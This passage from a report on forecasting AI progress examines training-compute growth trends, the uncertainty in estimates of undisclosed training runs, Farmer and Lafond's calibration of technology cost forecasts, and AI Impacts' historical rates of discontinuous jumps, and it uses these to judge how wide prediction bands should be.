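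Forecasts from 2020 did better. With data from before GPT-3, Epoch AI found growth of 3.2 times a year for notable models and 6.9 times for frontier models, meaning the ten largest at any time. Starting from GPT-3's $3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, growth of three to seven times a year gives the following ranges:

| Model | Range from earlier data | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 0.7–7 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 2 × 10²⁵ |
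| Gemini Ultra, December 2023 | 1.5–30 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁵ |

Both estimates fall well inside their ranges. But after three and a half years the top of the second range is twenty times the bottom, and because the two models are from the same year, they provide little more than one independent test.

The choice of data also affects the estimated recent trend. Epoch AI found strong evidence in 2024 that frontier growth had slowed around 2018, to 4.2 times a year. That figure leaves out two versions of AlphaGo, and including them lowers it to 3.3 times a year. Compounded over five years, the two rates give results that differ by a factor of more than three.

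### Why compute might be smoother than ability

A new training method can spread in months, but a larger training run needs chips, electricity, buildings and money. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so a forecaster can see much of the next two years' capacity under construction. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) count compute trends among the few forecasting inputs with real predictive signal, because these trends follow from hardware economics.

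These constraints limit total capacity, though, much more than any single run. According to Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, one frontier training run occupies only about 2.5% of the installed capacity of leading AI chips, so a company can train a far larger model than before without anyone adding capacity. The largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, has the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, each of which performs roughly $10^{15}$ operations a second. At 40% of full speed, it could do about $5 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP in 100 days, ten times the largest known training run. The 2015 jump seems to have happened this way. Sevilla and colleagues attribute it to companies' willingness to spend more, which did not require a jump in chip supply.

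The supply of computing power has not grown at a steady rate either. The computing power of newly sold AI chips grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown by a factor of only 2.5 a year since 2024. Chip performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to a new generation. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* also reports that the computing power of Google TPUs shipped by Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

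### The projection to 2030

*AI in 2030* projects that the largest models of 2030 will use 1,000 times as much compute as the largest when it was written. It argues that there would be enough chips, power, money and data for this, with a training cluster costing about $200 billion. Fourfold annual growth gives a 1,000-fold increase in five years. Sixfold annual growth, the top of Epoch AI's interval, gives almost 7,800-fold, so uncertainty about the pace alone produces nearly an eightfold range. The projection also assumes that the trend continues. Epoch AI lists investor sentiment, regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and automated AI research as the most credible reasons it might not.

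Growth in training compute will probably slow when training runs stop getting longer. Their length has been multiplying by about 1.4 each year, but Epoch AI calculates that runs of more than about nine months are not worthwhile, because runs started later can use better hardware and methods. Frontier runs would reach that length around 2027 (interval 2025 to 2029). If nothing made up for the lost growth in run length, compute would grow about 3.6 times a year instead of 5, and after four years it would be just over a quarter of what it would otherwise have been.

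The other limit on training compute is the installed capacity of AI chips. *AI in 2030* puts growth in frontier training compute at four to five times a year and growth in installed capacity at 2.3 times a year. If a run starts at 2.5% of capacity and both rates continue, a single run would need every leading AI chip in the world after five to seven years. The trend has to slow before then unless chip production speeds up. A forecaster can use this limit to cut off the top of a long-range band, which is rarely possible with an ability score.

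Spending data from 2026 show no slowdown so far. Anthropic spent nearly 10 billion dollars on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, compared with 433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. But this money also pays for experiments and for serving customers, so the totals don't measure the size of the largest training run.

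Smooth growth in training compute would not guarantee smooth growth in ability. According to a summary by Globaia, METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as an explanation for Anthropic's recent speed-up. Compute could therefore have stayed within its prediction band while ability moved outside its own.

### Runs that nobody discloses

Most of the recent points on the compute curve are estimates. In 2025 Epoch AI listed 33 models that were probably trained with at least $10^{25}$ FLOP. It rated 9 of the estimates as high-precision, 14 as low-precision and 10 as speculative. Only one developer, Inflection, had announced the figure. Epoch AI estimated the rest from information such as the number of parameters and the size of the dataset, the hardware and training time, or executives' remarks about cost.

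Epoch AI labels a training compute estimate "confident" if it should be within a factor of 3 of the truth, "likely" if within a factor of 10, and "speculative" if within a factor of 30. If compute grows fivefold a year, those factors correspond to 8, 17 and 25 months of growth.

Errors of this size can contribute more to a band's width than the scatter of the runs around the trend. Suppose a 95% band for the true compute of the largest runs extends a factor of 4 either side of the trend. If the published estimates have independent errors that stay within a factor of 10 in 95% of cases, a 95% band for the next published estimate must extend a factor of about 14 either side.

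The errors are probably not all independent. When a developer discloses too little, Epoch AI infers compute from benchmark scores. In tests on models with known compute, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5. If a better training method raises scores without using more compute, the inferred compute rises anyway, so a series containing such estimates is no longer independent evidence about inputs. Epoch AI doesn't use this method for reasoning models, whose scores may relate differently to training compute, so several of them have no numerical estimate.

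Missing disclosures can also look like a slowdown. Grok-3, released in February 2025, used an estimated $4.6 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. In September 2026 Epoch AI's summary still listed its successor, Grok 4, as the largest known run, at about $5 \times 10^{26}$. Growth of five times a year would have raised the record about thirteenfold by then. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes companies putting much of their compute into experiments before committing to very large runs, so they may have held back. But larger runs may also have taken place in secret, so a forecaster who predicted thirteenfold growth can't tell whether the forecast was wrong.

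### Fifty-three technologies and thousands of forecasts

Sarma and colleagues say that AI forecasting has too few resolved forecasts for calibration, but there are plenty for technology costs. Farmer and Lafond, whose random walk with drift and error formula appeared earlier, ran the closest large test of the kind of band this report discusses.

They started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount, including transistors, solar panels, DNA sequencing and beer. For each technology, they took every possible starting year, estimated the drift and volatility from the previous five yearly changes, and forecast every later year in the record. This produced 8,212 forecasts, of which 6,391 were for 20 years ahead or less. They divided each error by the technology's estimated volatility so that they could combine errors from different technologies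 in one distribution.

Errors grew with the forecast horizon in almost exactly the way the formula predicts, but they were too large. The average squared error was about twice what a random walk with independent shocks implies. Farmer and Lafond explained the excess with the carry-over of shocks described earlier:

$$y_t - y_{t-1} = \mu + v_t + \theta v_{t-1}$$

Here $y_t$ is the logarithm of the cost, $\mu$ is the drift, $v_t$ is this year's shock and $\theta$ is the share of last year's shock that carries over. With $\theta = 0.63$, the predicted errors matched the observed ones across all 20 horizons, and the pooled errors closely followed the predicted Student t distribution.

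Farmer and Lafond used simulation to test the model's predicted distribution of forecast errors, because overlapping forecasts share data. They generated 10,000 artificial datasets of the same size from the model and measured how far each one's errors deviated from the predicted distribution. With $\theta = 0.63$, between 16% and 21% of the artificial datasets deviated more than the real one, depending on the measure, so the real errors are consistent with the model. With $\theta = 0.25$, the average from the individual cost series, at most about 1% did. The evidence against independent shocks was even stronger.

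The correction makes long-range bands about 38% wider. Without it, a 95% band from a long record would contain only about 84% of outcomes many years ahead, even if the drift and volatility were known.

This is good evidence that bands for technological progress can have roughly the right coverage over 20 years. It is especially encouraging that the data included changes of trend, which Farmer and Lafond did not remove, and that they found little sign of heavy tails. There are some reservations:

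- They chose 0.63 because it matched these same errors, so the corrected bands have not faced a fresh set of technologies.
- They selected technologies by whether costs had fallen over the whole record, which a forecaster at the time could not have known. The rule excluded nuclear power, whose cost rose.
- Of the 53 technologies, 39 are chemicals or metals, which makes the sample less varied than it sounds.
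- At horizons beyond 11 years, progress tended to be slower than predicted.

The pooling also makes the test possible. Farmer and Lafond assume that all technologies follow the same kind of process and differ only in drift and volatility. If AI fits this assumption, a forecaster can use the $\theta$ estimated from the other technologies, as Farmer and Lafond did for solar panels, instead of estimating it from a short record.

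The AI measure closest to Farmer and Lafond's data is chip performance per dollar, which has grown by 49% a year since 2023. They found that faster-improving technologies are also more volatile, and their fitted line implies a yearly standard deviation of 0.32 in natural logarithms for a technology improving at that pace. With $\theta = 0.63$ and the pace treated as known, the central forecast for five years ahead is a 7-fold improvement. The 95% band runs from 1.1-fold to 47-fold, and few published charts of AI trends have bands nearly that wide.

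Training compute fits the comparison less well because it is a quantity, not a unit cost. Farmer and Lafond warn that production seems more likely than cost to depart systematically from exponential growth. Knowing production also does not improve cost forecasts much. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared cost forecasts based on time with those based on cumulative production, and in the vast majority of cases the two missed in the same direction by similar amounts.

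### Technologies that jumped

Farmer and Lafond mostly took whatever cost data they could find, whereas AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, deliberately looked for jumps in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020). The group gathered about ninety suggestions of possible jumps from acquaintances, public questions on Facebook and Quora, and a bounty (AI Impacts, 2019). It ended up with 21 case studies covering 38 trends.

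AI Impacts measured each jump in years of earlier progress. Suppose a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. If it now stands at 800, it has made 100 years' worth of progress in 5 years, a jump of 95 years. AI Impacts recorded every jump of at least 10 years and called those of at least 100 years large. It called a jump robust if it judged the earlier trend clear enough for the jump to be a definite departure from it.

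| Type of jump | Number of jumps | Trends with at least one, out of 38 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years or more | 88 | 20 |
| 100 years or more | 39 | 15 |
| 10 years or more, robust | 20 | 16 |
| 100 years or more, robust | 14 | 12 |

Many jumps shared a cause, as when one tall building broke several height records. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) traces the 14 large, robust jumps to ten events. The energy released per weight of explosive jumped by about 7,000 years of progress with nuclear weapons, and the speed of messages across the Atlantic jumped by about 2,000 years with the telegraph cable of 1858. Grace found no jump of even 10 years in the two AI trends, which were chess programs' ratings from 1984 to 2018 and image-recognition errors around AlexNet, the 2012 neural network that made deep learning famous.

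Whether a change counts as a jump also depends on the curve fitted to the past, as it did for the ECI in November 2026. The size of the Royal Navy's largest ships jumped 17 times on two measures if the trend was linear or exponential, but never if it was hyperbolic.

### From counts to a jump rate

On average, each of AI Impacts' trends had one large, robust jump per thousand years, and 1.4% of new observations were such jumps. Applied to AI, the yearly rate gives a 1% chance of a large jump in a decade. The rate per observation gives a chance of about 9% in a single year, because the ECI has had about seven new records a year since reasoning models arrived. The data don't show which rate is right, though the yearly rate looks low because many of the historical trends cover centuries with few observations.

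Both rates are probably too high as estimates for ordinary technologies, because people suggested these cases for their apparent jumps. AI Impacts calls its frequencies a loose upper bound. The rates may also overstate how often AI measures jump, because jumps were rarer where people were directly trying to improve the measure. Of the 88 jumps, 73 came from 16 trends in product features, such as ship size or building height. Six trends that measured how well a product served its purpose had only two jumps in total, neither large. An ability index resembles the second group, but training compute looks more like ship size, because someone with enough money can simply increase it.

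The reason to use AI Impacts' jump rates is that they cover many technologies and long periods, whereas AI has one short history. They support a low probability for a jump worth a century of earlier progress, but a much smaller jump is enough to take AI progress outside a prediction band. The least-squares band for the November 2026 ECI record extended 3.1 points either side, which is less than three months of progress. AI Impacts' lowest threshold for a jump is 10 years of progress, more than 40 times as much.

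None of AI's known breaks would have met that 10-year threshold. The compute jump of 2015 equaled roughly five years of earlier progress. OpenAI's o1 was nearly 13 points above a trend that had been rising 2.3 points a year, which put it between five and six years ahead. The record of November 2026 was about five months ahead of its trend. At today's pace, a 10-year jump in training compute would mean a run nearly ten million times larger than expected.

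For jumps that matter to a band, a forecaster therefore has to rely on AI's own record, which contains very few. Training compute has had one clear jump at the frontier since 2010, or about 0.06 a year, with a 95% interval from 0.002 to 0.3 if jumps arrive independently at a constant rate. The ECI had one in less than four years, when reasoning models arrived, or about 0.27 a year, with an interval from 0.007 to 1.5. A rate of 0.27 is close to the invented rate that cut a calm band's one-year coverage to 74% in the earlier example, but the interval also includes rates at which the band would lose almost no coverage and rates at which it would usually fail.
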